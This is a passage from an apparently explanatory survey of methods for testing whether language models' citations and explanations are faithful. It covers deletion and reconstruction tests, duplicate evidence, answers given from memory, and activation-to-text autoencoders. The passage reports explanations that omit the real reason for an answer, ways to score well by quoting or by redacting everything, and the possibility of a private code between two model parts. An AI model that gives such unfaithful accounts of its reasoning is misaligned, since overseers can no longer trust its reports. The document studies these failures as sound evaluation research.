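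The results varied widely by model and task. With listed words, Llama2-70B did well on only two of the four tasks, while the much smaller Mistral-7B was by far the best on film reviews. When the models did the redacting, Falcon-40B led on film reviews. These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The procedure needs only the model's answers, not probabilities, so it works with closed commercial models. A model could pass by redacting the entire text, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

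A better control is to remove the same amount of other material. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) did this with agents that search a knowledge graph, a network of entities such as people and films joined by their relations. An agent typically visited 10 to 12 entities before answering and cited about two. The researchers removed either the cited entities or an equal amount of other material chosen at random, then had the agent start again on the same question. They excluded questions that the underlying model, Mistral Small 4, could answer without the graph, leaving 25.

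The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The second system must submit its evidence before its answer, the third may cite only entities it has visited, and the last retrieves everything in a single step.

| System | Nothing removed | Cited removed | Random removed | Only cited kept | Visited but uncited removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 76% | 36% | 84% | 68% | 68% |
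| Evidence first | 80% | 32% | 76% | 28% | 68% |
| Visited only | 72% | 40% | 80% | 24% | 60% |
| Single-step retrieval | 60% | 28% | 59% | 48% | 56% |

Removing the cited entities cut accuracy by 32 to 48 points, while removing random material made little difference. The test had 25 questions, so each is worth 4 points, but the gaps are large and appear in all four systems. Because each agent searched afresh, the result shows that the systems generally need the cited entities to answer such questions. It is only indirect evidence that the original runs used them.

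It is less clear whether the citations were incomplete. When only the cited entities remained, the standard agent lost just two questions, but the two agents with stricter citation rules fell below 30%. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the answers depended on context the agents had not cited. The agents may instead have been unable to navigate the reduced graph. When the graph stayed whole and only the text attached to uncited entities was blocked, the stricter agents recovered to 60% and 64%. They seem to have needed the uncited entities largely to reach the evidence. Whether citations should include such entities depends on whether the reader wants to check the answer or retrace the search.

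Removing the entities an agent had visited but not cited lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points, or one to three questions. It changed the three agents' answers in 32% to 44% of cases, only slightly more often than random removal did (31% to 36%), even though it removed several times as many entities. Much of this could be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the search with nothing removed would show how much.

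Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a more striking case of uncited influence. They gave Qwen2.5-3B ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited exactly the two documents the benchmark lists as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document in turn. By their measure, seven of the eight uncited documents influenced the output, and one of the two cited documents did not.

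Their measure is a weighted sum,

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

where each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so at least half of the documents will normally qualify, however small their effects. In this case the effects were not small. The average score was 0.97, and since no score can exceed 1, the lowest of the ten must have been at least 0.65. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Removing the cited document that supposedly had no influence therefore changed the output a great deal as well.

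Faizan and Alharthi suggest that documents about other American film-makers helped steer the model towards its answer. An equally good explanation is that this small model rewords its answer after almost any change to the input. The measure compares words, not meanings, so "yes" and "both were American" would count as completely different answers. The example does show that a model's citations can match the reference citations perfectly while its answer is still highly sensitive to uncited documents. How common this is remains unknown, because Faizan and Alharthi did not run the deletions on the full set of 7,405 questions, which would have taken about 11 runs per question.

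### Removing what the explanation leaves out

If uncited material does influence answers, one remedy is to remove it. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Nahian, Guttag and Matton (2026) have a model answer a question and explain its answer. They then remove from the input every concept that the model did not credit in its explanation, and ask again. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and mentions only the applicant's income. The method would delete the age, the postcode and anything else the explanation left out, then have the model decide again.

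This method uses the sufficiency test as a repair. If the decision stays the same, the income was enough. If it changes, something the explanation didn't mention had affected the first decision, and the second decision can no longer depend on it directly. Across two datasets and several model families, the method produced more faithful explanations, by two separate measures, than ordinary prompting or prompts that asked for faithful explanations. It does not require access to the model's weights.

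The improvement comes from changing what the model can respond to, not from explaining the original answer better. A user who wants to know why the bank's usual system rejected the application would still not find out. The method also addresses only incomplete explanations, which omit something that mattered and are one of the two faults that Nahian and colleagues distinguish. An unsound explanation, which credits something that did not matter, could remain unchanged because everything it mentions stays in the input. To detect that fault, a tester would have to delete the income and see whether the model still rejects the application.

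## When do tests that hide evidence mislead?

A deletion test can miss evidence that the model used. The answer may stay the same after the cited span is removed because the same fact appears elsewhere in the input, or because the model learned it in training or can guess it. The test can also make a span's content seem more important than it was, since the answer may change for other reasons, such as the gap disrupting the model's processing or the tester removing a lot of text.

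### Copies of the same fact

Suppose the ferry model also receives passage D, a harbour notice that gives the same engine fault as the cause. D is a copy, meaning another place in the input that establishes the same fact. Hiding passage A will leave the answer unchanged, even if the model took the answer from A, because it can still use D.

Yuan and colleagues measured how common copies of evidence are in long documents such as company reports and academic papers. One question in their data is about the peak share of voters who thought an election campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The official evidence is a chart on page 7 showing 92%, but the same figure appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

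They split each answer into the facts it needs and searched the whole document for each place that establishes one of those facts by itself. A strict copy of a fact had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" did not count as a strict copy of 33%. Of the 154 test questions to which this applied, 19.5% had a strict copy outside the annotated evidence. In a larger sample that included these questions, the rate was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorials. On a second benchmark, where models choose their evidence from 15 retrieved candidates, 28% of questions had a candidate outside the official evidence that supplied a required fact on its own.

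The true rates are probably higher. Claude did the annotation, and two people independently checked a sample. On the long documents, they confirmed all 15 questions that Claude had marked as having copies, but both also found copies in 2 of the 15 it had marked as having none. Correcting for these misses would raise the 19.5% rate to about 30%, though this correction is based on only 15 questions.

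To see how copies affect deletion tests, Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages at a time and covered parts of the pages with grey boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced lines with a marker. They tested facts that had a copy among the six pages and control facts for which a text search had found no copy. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

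| Model | Copy present, annotated region hidden | Copy present, every instance hidden | No copy found, annotated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

When a fact also appeared outside the annotated region, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct with only the annotated region hidden but became wrong with every instance hidden. A tester who hid only the annotated region would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the covering itself explains little of this effect. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers on repeated facts.

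### Necessity, dependence and the passage the model read

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Region necessity:** does the answer change when the tester hides one region?
- **Dependence on the fact:** does the answer change when the tester hides every instance of the fact?
- **Source attribution:** which instance did the model read?

Passages A and D state the same fact, so neither is necessary when both are in the input, but the answer may still depend on that fact. If the answer stays the same when one passage is hidden, that doesn't show that the model ignored the documents.

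Hiding passages cannot show which one the model read. One model might read A and turn to D only if A is missing, while another does the reverse. Both answer "an engine fault" when the tester hides nothing, only A, or only D, and both fail when the tester hides A and D together. Those are all the possible combinations, so the test cannot distinguish the two models, even though a citation of A would be faithful only for the first.

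If hiding A lowers the answer's probability more than hiding D does, the model may have relied more on A. But the model may also be less confident with D alone because D is less clearly worded. Changing A so that it identifies the steering as the cause would show which passage the model follows when the two disagree, but this might not be the passage it used when they agreed.

### What copies do to other methods

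EVICT withholds an answer if the model still gives it after the cited region is hidden. Even if Qwen2.5-VL always cited the annotated region, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers on facts with a copy, rather than the 16% mentioned earlier. With the regions the model actually cited, which mostly missed the evidence, EVICT withheld 89% of correct answers on facts with a copy and 69% on facts without one.

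ContextCite, which estimates each passage's influence from many random deletions, divides the credit among copies. Suppose the ferry model gives the right answer whenever A or D is present, and each run keeps each passage with a probability of one-half. Removing A matters only in the half of runs where D is also missing, so A gets half the weight it would have on its own, and D gets the other half. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

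The experiment with Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. When a copy was present, the annotated block of text scored about a third as much as such blocks did in the controls, and its average rank fell from about 3rd to 13th. All the instances together scored about as much as a single block in the controls. A low score for a cited passage can therefore mean that several passages share the credit. The rankings changed a good deal between 64 and 128 runs, so we can infer little about any one question from these averages.

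Copies also distort scores on tests that don't hide evidence. A model that cites a copy may lose marks for a good citation, as with alternative sources in scholarly writing. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies, 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, while a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th. The Qwen model cited fewer passages, and the original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy. On questions with a copy on another page, the standard scoring also understated how often search systems ranked a suitable page first, by 13 to 24 percentage points.

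Benchmarks that use masking to find the correct evidence may contain too few questions with copies. DocAttriBench identifies the evidence on a page by masking one element at a time, then filters out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions without copies and 37% of those with copies. Yuan and colleagues had no access to the filtering records, so they could not confirm that the filter caused the difference.

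### Hiding the copies as well

The obvious remedy is to hide every copy, but few datasets list them. Yuan and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-VL find them in three steps:

1. The model reads the region under test and writes down the fact it provides, along with key strings such as names and numbers.
2. A search collects other blocks of text that contain a key string or seem relevant to the fact.
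3. The model checks whether each block establishes the fact by itself, and the tester hides every block that passes.

In three models, the automatic method lowered the survival of correct answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Hiding every annotated instance in the same way lowered it to 20–24%, so the automatic method achieved about 78% of that reduction. Hiding random blocks of the same extra area changed survival by less than 5 percentage points.

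A simpler rule, which hides every block that contains a key string, lowered survival to 8–21%. But it hid three times as much of the page, since a string like "41%" can appear in unrelated places. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the control questions, compared with 3.3% for the method with the checking step. Across whole documents, though, the method with the checking step found only about 55% of the pages that had a copy.

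A search for copies of the hidden evidence will not find different evidence for the same conclusion. In one example from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), a person marked the words that made a Wikipedia comment a personal attack but missed a second insult. Deleting the marked words lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001. The two insults say different things, but either is enough to make the comment a personal attack.

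### Answers from memory or guesswork

A model may be able to answer a question without any passage. The basic control is a no-document baseline, in which the tester asks the question with no sources.

Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, tested eleven models on questions about Mexican financial regulation. On 98 questions whose retrieved passages contained the full answer, the models scored 97% to 100%. Without the passages, and with permission to decline, they scored 16% to 36% on the same questions. On 56 other questions, for which the search had found nothing, they scored 34% to 89%. The same deletion test could therefore mean very different things for two models. Language models did most of the checking and marking in this study, with no validated check by human experts.

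The choice of questions matters as much as the model. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), four models correctly answered between 73% and 93% of CounterFact questions without any context, but only 39% to 61% of ConflictBank questions. If removing a cited passage left 70% of answers unchanged, that would be unremarkable on CounterFact but would need an explanation on ConflictBank.

A retrieved passage may also look relevant without containing the answer. Hu and colleagues found 22 questions for which the retrieved passages contained none of the necessary facts. For nine of these, at least one model gave the right answer from memory. A citation to those passages would still have looked reasonable.

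Researchers can use the baseline to exclude every question that the model can answer without documents, as Terrenzi and colleagues did with their search agents. This misses some answers from memory, because the rest of the document can help the model remember. Yuan and colleagues looked at 19 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol failed without a document but answered correctly when given the document with the annotated evidence hidden. In 14 cases, the fact was still visible or the model could infer it. In the other five, the model seems to have recalled the published source, presumably because the remaining pages showed which report the question was about. For InternVL3, 3 of 11 such answers were guesses among a few options.

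A better baseline therefore keeps the rest of the document and hides every known mention of the fact. If the model still gives the same answer, it probably remembered it, guessed it or worked it out from the remaining text, though the tester may also have missed a mention.

Guessing is easiest when there are few possible answers. One of the classifiers that Carton and colleagues tested labels comments as attacks or not, and it predicts "no attack" even for an empty input. Almost any explanation of a "no attack" verdict will then seem sufficient, including one that highlights nothing. To correct for this, they compare each score with the model's output on an empty input. In ERASER's notation, with m(empty) for that output, their formulas amount to

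normalized necessity = (m(x) − m(x without E)) / (m(x) − m(empty))

normalized sufficiency = (m(E alone) − m(empty)) / (m(x) − m(empty))

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 set to the nearer end. Higher is better for both.

The ferry probabilities used earlier were 0.5 with all the passages, 0.1 without A, 0.4 with A alone and 0.1 with no passages. They give a normalized necessity of 0.4 / 0.4, or 1, and a normalized sufficiency of 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. But if the model gave the answer a probability of 0.45 without any passages, the denominator would be 0.05, and a tiny change in any of the probabilities would change the scores a lot. Such a question is of little use for testing a citation under any scoring method.

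### Invented and conflicting facts

Another remedy is to use facts the model cannot have memorized. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictional versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers, following rules that kept the results coherent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still add up.

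If a model answers correctly about an invented company, it must have used the document or guessed. But invented facts make the task harder. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, all nine models did worse on the fictional versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on the fictional reasoning questions repeated the real answer, which suggests that reciting memorized answers explains little of the drop. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a document in some less direct way, so the drop does not show how many of the original answers came from memory.

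Partly invented documents may be worse for these tests than wholly invented ones. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered. They attribute the drop to conflict between the document and what the model learned in training about the entities that are still real. A tester who invents facts should therefore replace all the related ones too. Even then, the result shows only that the model can use such a document. The model might still answer from memory when the facts are real.

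Instead of hiding a fact, a tester can change only that fact so that it conflicts with the model's memory, as Abbas and colleagues did with numbers. An answer that follows the change is more informative than one that survives a deletion, because the surviving answer could have come from memory or another passage. The new fact has to be plausible, because models rely on memory more often when a passage looks wrong. It also has to replace the old one everywhere it appears, or the model will be given passages that disagree.

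### Inputs with unnatural gaps

Hiding text may produce an input unlike any the model was trained on. If passage A becomes a row of blanks, the model's answer might change because the blanks are unfamiliar, even if the answer had not depended on A. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that even models trained to fill in blanks usually have only 12% to 15% of the words masked during training, whereas a deletion test may mask up to 100%.

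An early solution, called remove and retrain, makes the gaps part of the training data. The researcher removes the supposedly important words from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random words, the supposedly important words did matter. Madsen and colleagues list three problems with this method. It takes a lot of compute, because each amount of removal requires a new model. It tests the new model, which may rely on different clues from the original. Removing the words can also leak the correct label.

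The leak arises because the label affects which words are removed. Suppose a method removes emotional adjectives from positive film reviews and the word "not" from negative ones. The new model could learn to use the positions of the gaps to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, without understanding the remaining words.

A similar problem may have affected a retraining experiment by Carton and colleagues, who kept only the words that people had marked as important. Retraining on this shortened text improved accuracy on four of six datasets, which suggests that unfamiliar input had caused part of the earlier loss. On E-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, the retrained model beat one that saw the full text. But people had marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other and only 16% when the two were neutral, so the length of the shortened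 text could have given away the label. Carton and colleagues did not test for this.

Madsen and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs from the start, so that the tester never has to retrain it. During fine-tuning, they leave half of the examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in each of the others. To test an explanation method, they mask the words it ranks highest, apply the method again to what remains, and repeat until every word is masked. They count the explanation as faithful only if the model performs worse than it does when they mask words at random. Recalculating the ranking at each step matters because a word can become important once its duplicate is masked.

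Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked inputs are familiar to the model, by comparing its internal activations on them with those on randomly masked examples. Passing means that the check found no difference, which does not prove that the inputs are familiar. They tried the approach with RoBERTa, an older language model, on 16 classification datasets. Explanation methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful, presumably because gaps no longer disrupted the model.

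Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this idea from fine-tuning to pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked words in ordinary text, so a missing word is a normal part of its input. They count an explanation based on removing text as faithful only if training prepared the model for that kind of removal and the explanation predicts the effect of the removal closely enough. By this standard, most deletion tests on ordinary language models are not valid.

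That doesn't seem to be enough reason to discard the results, but it is a good reason to check how the model reacts to gaps. The reaction was modest in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where random boxes changed at most about 10% of answers. They had told the models that boxes might cover parts of the page and had allowed them to reply "Not answerable".

Training on masked text may not prepare a model for the loss of a whole passage. In the standard scheme that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe, each word is masked independently with the same probability. At a rate of 50%, a given 20-word sentence would be fully masked about once in a million examples, and about half of the surrounding text would be masked too. The model would almost never see one sentence missing from otherwise intact text. Training might also make it better at guessing hidden words, so more of its answers could stay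 the same after a deletion.

Models that learn to abstain can also learn the wrong cue. If the correct answer is "unknown" for every training image with a black box, a model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever a box appears. *DeFacto* (2025) therefore includes images in which the boxes cover irrelevant regions and the original answer is still correct, so the model has to learn to detect whether the evidence is missing.

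### How much the tester removes

Removing a long passage usually changes the output more than removing a short one. A model that cites whole pages can therefore seem to rely on its citations more than a model that cites single sentences. ERASER controls for this by comparing against random words, and Yuan and colleagues compare against random boxes of equal area.

The position of the hidden text may also matter, because models can pay more attention to some parts of a document than to others. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) uses "sham masking", which hides text of the same length at a similar position outside the evidence. This control does not account for what the text is about. A cited sentence is more likely than a random one to be about the subject of the question, so hiding it could change the answer just by removing context. A stricter control would hide another sentence on the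 same subject that does not contain the answer.

Comparisons of explanation methods should remove the same amount of text for each method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore uses the same number of words for each method on a given input and includes a random baseline that matches the average number.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that comparisons can be badly misleading when methods keep different amounts of text. It examines two evaluation scores that treat a word's importance, a number from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping it. On film reviews, random importance values kept 80 words on average, while several established methods kept about 20. The random values beat six of seven real methods on the sufficiency score, mainly because the model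 had more text to work with.

Their correction raises every importance score s to a power α, chosen so that the average of the new scores equals a target π:

average of s^α = π

If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Keeping 30% of the words on average requires an α of about 2.7, which changes the scores to roughly 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

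With this correction, random scores ranked last on average for sufficiency in both language models tested. For necessity, they still matched or beat three of the eight explanation methods in each model. Most methods did better than chance only when more than half of the text remained. The correction therefore removes an unfair advantage, but it also shows that some methods are barely better than picking words at random.

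Comparing equal amounts of text does not reveal padding within a citation. An explanation that cites the entire input is perfectly sufficient and, by these measures, perfectly necessary. Carton and colleagues therefore move random words, a few at a time, from the explanation back into the rest of the text. If the explanation stays sufficient after many words are removed, many of its words are irrelevant or redundant. If the model can also recover the answer from the rest of the text after only a few words are returned, redundancy is the more likely cause, because those few words are enough on their own.

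### A checklist of controls

1. Ask the original question several times to see how often the answer changes with nothing hidden.
2. Ask it without any documents, then with the documents but with every known instance of the fact hidden.
3. Search for copies, and report the effect of hiding the cited span separately from the effect of hiding all the copies.
4. Hide other text of the same length, in a similar place and on the same subject.
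5. Replace the fact with a plausible alternative in every copy, and see whether the answer follows.
6. Tell the model that text may be missing and that it may decline to answer. If possible, use a model trained on inputs with similar gaps.
7. When comparing explanation methods, make each one keep the same share of the input.

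## Can hidden evidence be rebuilt from the explanation?

A reconstruction test hides evidence from a reader, rather than from the model as a deletion test does, and checks how much of it the reader can restore using the explanation. The reader may be a person or a model. If the explanation helps, it must contain information about the evidence, but it is harder to tell whether that information accounts for the model's answer.

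### Measuring the gain

Let e be the hidden evidence, x the text that stays visible and r the explanation. The gain from having the explanation is

gain = log p(e | x, r) − log p(e | x)

where p is the probability that a language model, acting as the reader, gives to the hidden words. The second term is there because a reader can often guess part of what is missing.

In the ferry example, suppose the tester hides the words "engine fault" in passage A. From the rest of the passage alone, the reader gives these words a probability of 0.05. The explanation is that the ferry stopped because of a mechanical problem, and with it the reader raises the probability to 0.30. With natural logarithms, the gain is log 0.30 − log 0.05, or about 1.79. If the explanation had been that the storm stopped the ferry, and the probability had fallen to 0.01, the gain would have been about −1.61.

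Suppose the hidden word is "Berlin", in a sentence about the capital of Germany. The reader gives it a probability of 0.85 without the explanation and 0.90 with it, so the gain is only 0.06. The explanation might be as good as the one about the ferry, but its gain was limited by how predictable the word already was. The largest possible gain is −log p(e | x), which is about 0.16 for Berlin and 3.00 for the engine fault.

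An explanation can get close to that maximum by quoting the hidden words. "Passage A says 'engine fault'" would bring the probability close to 1 and the gain close to 3.00, compared with 1.79 for the explanation in the model's own words. An explanation that copied all three passages would score just as well whatever the tester hid, though it wouldn't show the reader which passage mattered. Limiting the length would discourage copying, as would hiding facts and accepting any wording of them. But even a short explanation in new words could score high without being faithful. The formula doesn't take into account the model that wrote the explanation, so someone else who read passage A and wrote the same sentence would get the same gain.

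Researchers used this idea for other purposes before applying it to explanations. BLANC, a 2020 method for scoring summaries, hides words in a document and measures how much better a language model fills them in when it also has the summary. Researchers have also used reconstruction to check a model's answers to math problems. They hide one of the numbers in the problem and have the model work it out, taking its original answer as correct. If the model gets a different number, its original answer is probably wrong.

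### Rebuilding the input from the stated reasons

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) judge a reconstruction by the model's prediction rather than by whether it recovers the original words. They build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and run the model on it. If the prediction changes, they count the explanation as unfaithful, because its reasons were not enough to produce the original prediction. This applies the sufficiency test for cited spans to free-text explanations.

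The main difficulty is turning an explanation into an input, and the researchers' methods depend on the task. In E-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Explanations in this dataset tend to follow templates, such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers used X and Y as the new pair of sentences. They kept only pairs in which both parts had a subject and a verb.

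In one example, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second describes them having a chat before going in to work. The model correctly answered "neutral", since nothing suggests that the people work there. But its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The rebuilt pair was "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", for which the model answered that the second follows from the first. The stated reason therefore can't account for the original answer.

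Each item in the other dataset, ComVE, has two sentences, and the model picks the one that defies common sense. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and had the model choose again. In one item, the absurd sentence was that crack addicts are addicted to chocolate milk, and the model's explanation for rejecting it was "Chocolate milk is not addictive." On the second choice, the model picked its own explanation as the sentence that defies common sense.

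A model could pass this version of the test without using the explanation, because the absurd sentence stays in the input and the model could recognise it again. A failure is more informative, since it means the model judged its own reason less sensible than the absurd sentence.

### Inserting a reason and looking for it in the explanation

In their other test, Atanasova and colleagues search for a word or short phrase that changes the prediction when inserted into the input, then check whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second described "a tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". Its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

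To find such insertions, they trained a second model to propose words that would push the prediction towards a different label. For each input, it tried four candidates at each of four positions. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines both methods and gives the range across four ways of training the explaining model, which was always built on T5-base, a small language model. CoS-E is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

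| Dataset | An insertion changed the prediction | It did, and the explanation omitted the insertion | Input could be rebuilt | Rebuilt input changed the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% | 39–45% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 49–59% | – | – |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 43–52% | 100% | 23–40% |

All the percentages are shares of the whole test set, which makes the reconstruction test look more lenient on E-SNLI than it was. Among the E-SNLI inputs that the researchers could rebuild, the prediction changed in about 17% to 24% of cases (this calculation is not in the paper). The paper's text gives up to 14% for E-SNLI, but its table shows no more than 9.7%.

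None of the four training methods consistently produced the most faithful explanations. In the reconstruction test, models that predicted and explained jointly did slightly better than separate models on E-SNLI but clearly worse on ComVE.

The insertion figures depend heavily on how many attempts the tester makes, because an input counts against the model if any attempt exposes an omission. If each of 16 attempts had an independent 3% chance of doing so, about 39% of inputs would count, and doubling the attempts would raise this to about 62%. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search would find more failures, and they warn against reading the percentages as the overall rate of unfaithful explanations.

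An explanation can also leave out the inserted word and still be accurate. The insertion might have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input, which then decided the answer. Atanasova and colleagues presume that the explanation should still mention the insertion. They expect such cases to be rare, but they did not test this. In one of their examples, the first sentence mentioned two women at a bar and the second mentioned three. Adding "together" to the second sentence changed the model's answer from "contradiction" to "entailment", with the explanation "Two women are three women." This explanation is absurd, but it might accurately describe the model's mistake.

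Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful either, because an explanation that repeats the whole input will always contain the inserted word. Quoting the hidden span to get a high gain exploits the same loophole. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) examines the trade-off between short and complete explanations in 75 newer models, and finds that larger and more capable models tend to be more faithful on tests of this kind.

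### Letting the model write the alternative inputs

Rules and templates work only for a few tasks. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose a more general method called self-consistent sufficiency, or SCSuff. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input.
2. The model explains its answer.
3. The same model receives the explanation and writes several other inputs that could have the same explanation.
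4. The model answers the question for each new input, and the tester compares these answers with the original one.

Let x be the original input, r the explanation and y an answer. The explanation is sufficient if

p(y | x) = average of p(y | x′) over inputs x′ that fit r

Knowing only the explanation should be enough to predict the model's answer as well as knowing the input would. SCSuff measures how far the two predictions differ.

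Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud and explains that the amount was high and the shop was far from the customer's home. The model then generates other large, distant payments and classifies each one. If it flags nearly all of them, the explanation was sufficient. If it flags only half, something the explanation left out must have affected the original decision.

The result depends on which other inputs the tester considers. Suppose the model flags large, distant payments only when they happen at night, but the explanation cites only size and distance. If 95% of such payments happen at night, the explanation predicts the model's answer quite well. If only half do, the same explanation of the same model predicts the answer no better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever the model's answer can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient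 for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. A sufficiency score therefore has no definite meaning until the tester specifies the distribution.

One option is to have the model write the inputs. They will reflect what the model treats as typical given the explanation, which should favour the explanation. If the model always assumes that suspicious payments happen at night, it will invent night-time payments and flag them, even though the explanation never mentioned the time. The explanation might also state the verdict ("this is clearly fraud"), and the model could then invent only blatant frauds.

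Even with these advantages, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. Scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its answers were. SCSuff's results agreed with those of more targeted tests where such tests were possible, such as planting a hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. The researchers could also predict which explanations would score very high or very low from the model's internal state at the final token, so a developer might be able to detect poor ones without generating the alternative inputs.

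An explanation can pass the insertion test by mentioning one decisive word. To be sufficient, it has to include everything the answer depended on, except what the model would fill in by default. Larger models could therefore improve on the insertion test without improving much on sufficiency, so the weak link with size may not conflict with the insertion results for 75 models.

A high SCSuff score would not show that the stated reasons were the real ones. Suppose the model flagged the payment because of the customer's name, but would have flagged any large, distant payment anyway. An explanation that mentions only the amount and the distance would be fully sufficient, but would omit the real reason for this decision.

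### Essay graders and their evidence

The same question applies to people's explanations. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (2026), Talsania, Shah and Dhage analysed 400 records of how ten expert tutors graded 100 narrative essays. The records included how the tutor applied the rubric and which passages the tutor cited as evidence. The researchers stored each record as a graph of linked items, deleted one kind of item at a time and reconstructed the score from the rest.

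Removing the rubric information changed the reconstructed scores substantially, while removing the cited passages changed them very little. Talsania and colleagues suggest that the passages may mainly have been justifications the tutors added afterwards.

If an answer can still be reconstructed after the cited evidence is hidden, the model may not have used that evidence, or it may have used it to reach an intermediate step that is still visible. The result doesn't favour either possibility. Suppose a tutor gives an essay 2 out of 5 for organisation because of a muddled paragraph, then adds up the marks. The paragraph affects the total only through the organisation mark, so anyone reconstructing the total needs that mark but not the paragraph, even though the paragraph was the whole reason for the mark. If another tutor gave 2 out of 5 on a general impression and looked for a bad paragraph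 afterwards, the record would look the same, and deleting the paragraph from it would have the same effect.

The study shows that the reconstruction worked without the passages once it had the rubric information. To find out whether the passages carry information of their own, the researchers could hide the rubric marks as well and see whether the passages help to restore them. Even if they did, that would not show that the tutors had used the passages. The most direct test would be to rewrite the cited paragraph so that it was no longer muddled and have tutors grade the essay again, ideally tutors who had not seen the original. If the mark for organisation rose more than it did after a similar improvement to an uncited paragraph, the cited passage probably affected the mark.

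The same problem can arise when a language model writes intermediate conclusions. If the ferry model first writes "cause: mechanical" and then bases its answer on that note, a reconstruction that includes the note will depend little on passage A.

### Turning an internal state into text and back

The hidden item can also be an activation, the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes for a token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to put activations into words. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor estimates the original activation from that description alone.

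Both parts first train on summaries by Claude, which receives a piece of text and guesses what a model reading it would be "thinking about". Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the original activation. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style helps keep the descriptions readable.

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

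FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If that error were 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

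After initial training on Claude's summaries, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more useful for recovering facts that the researchers expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation, though some gains were small.

Here too, the verbalizer could score well by copying the text the model had been reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, but the verbalizer could not copy everything, because descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens and many of the texts were longer. The two parts could also have developed a private code. However, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

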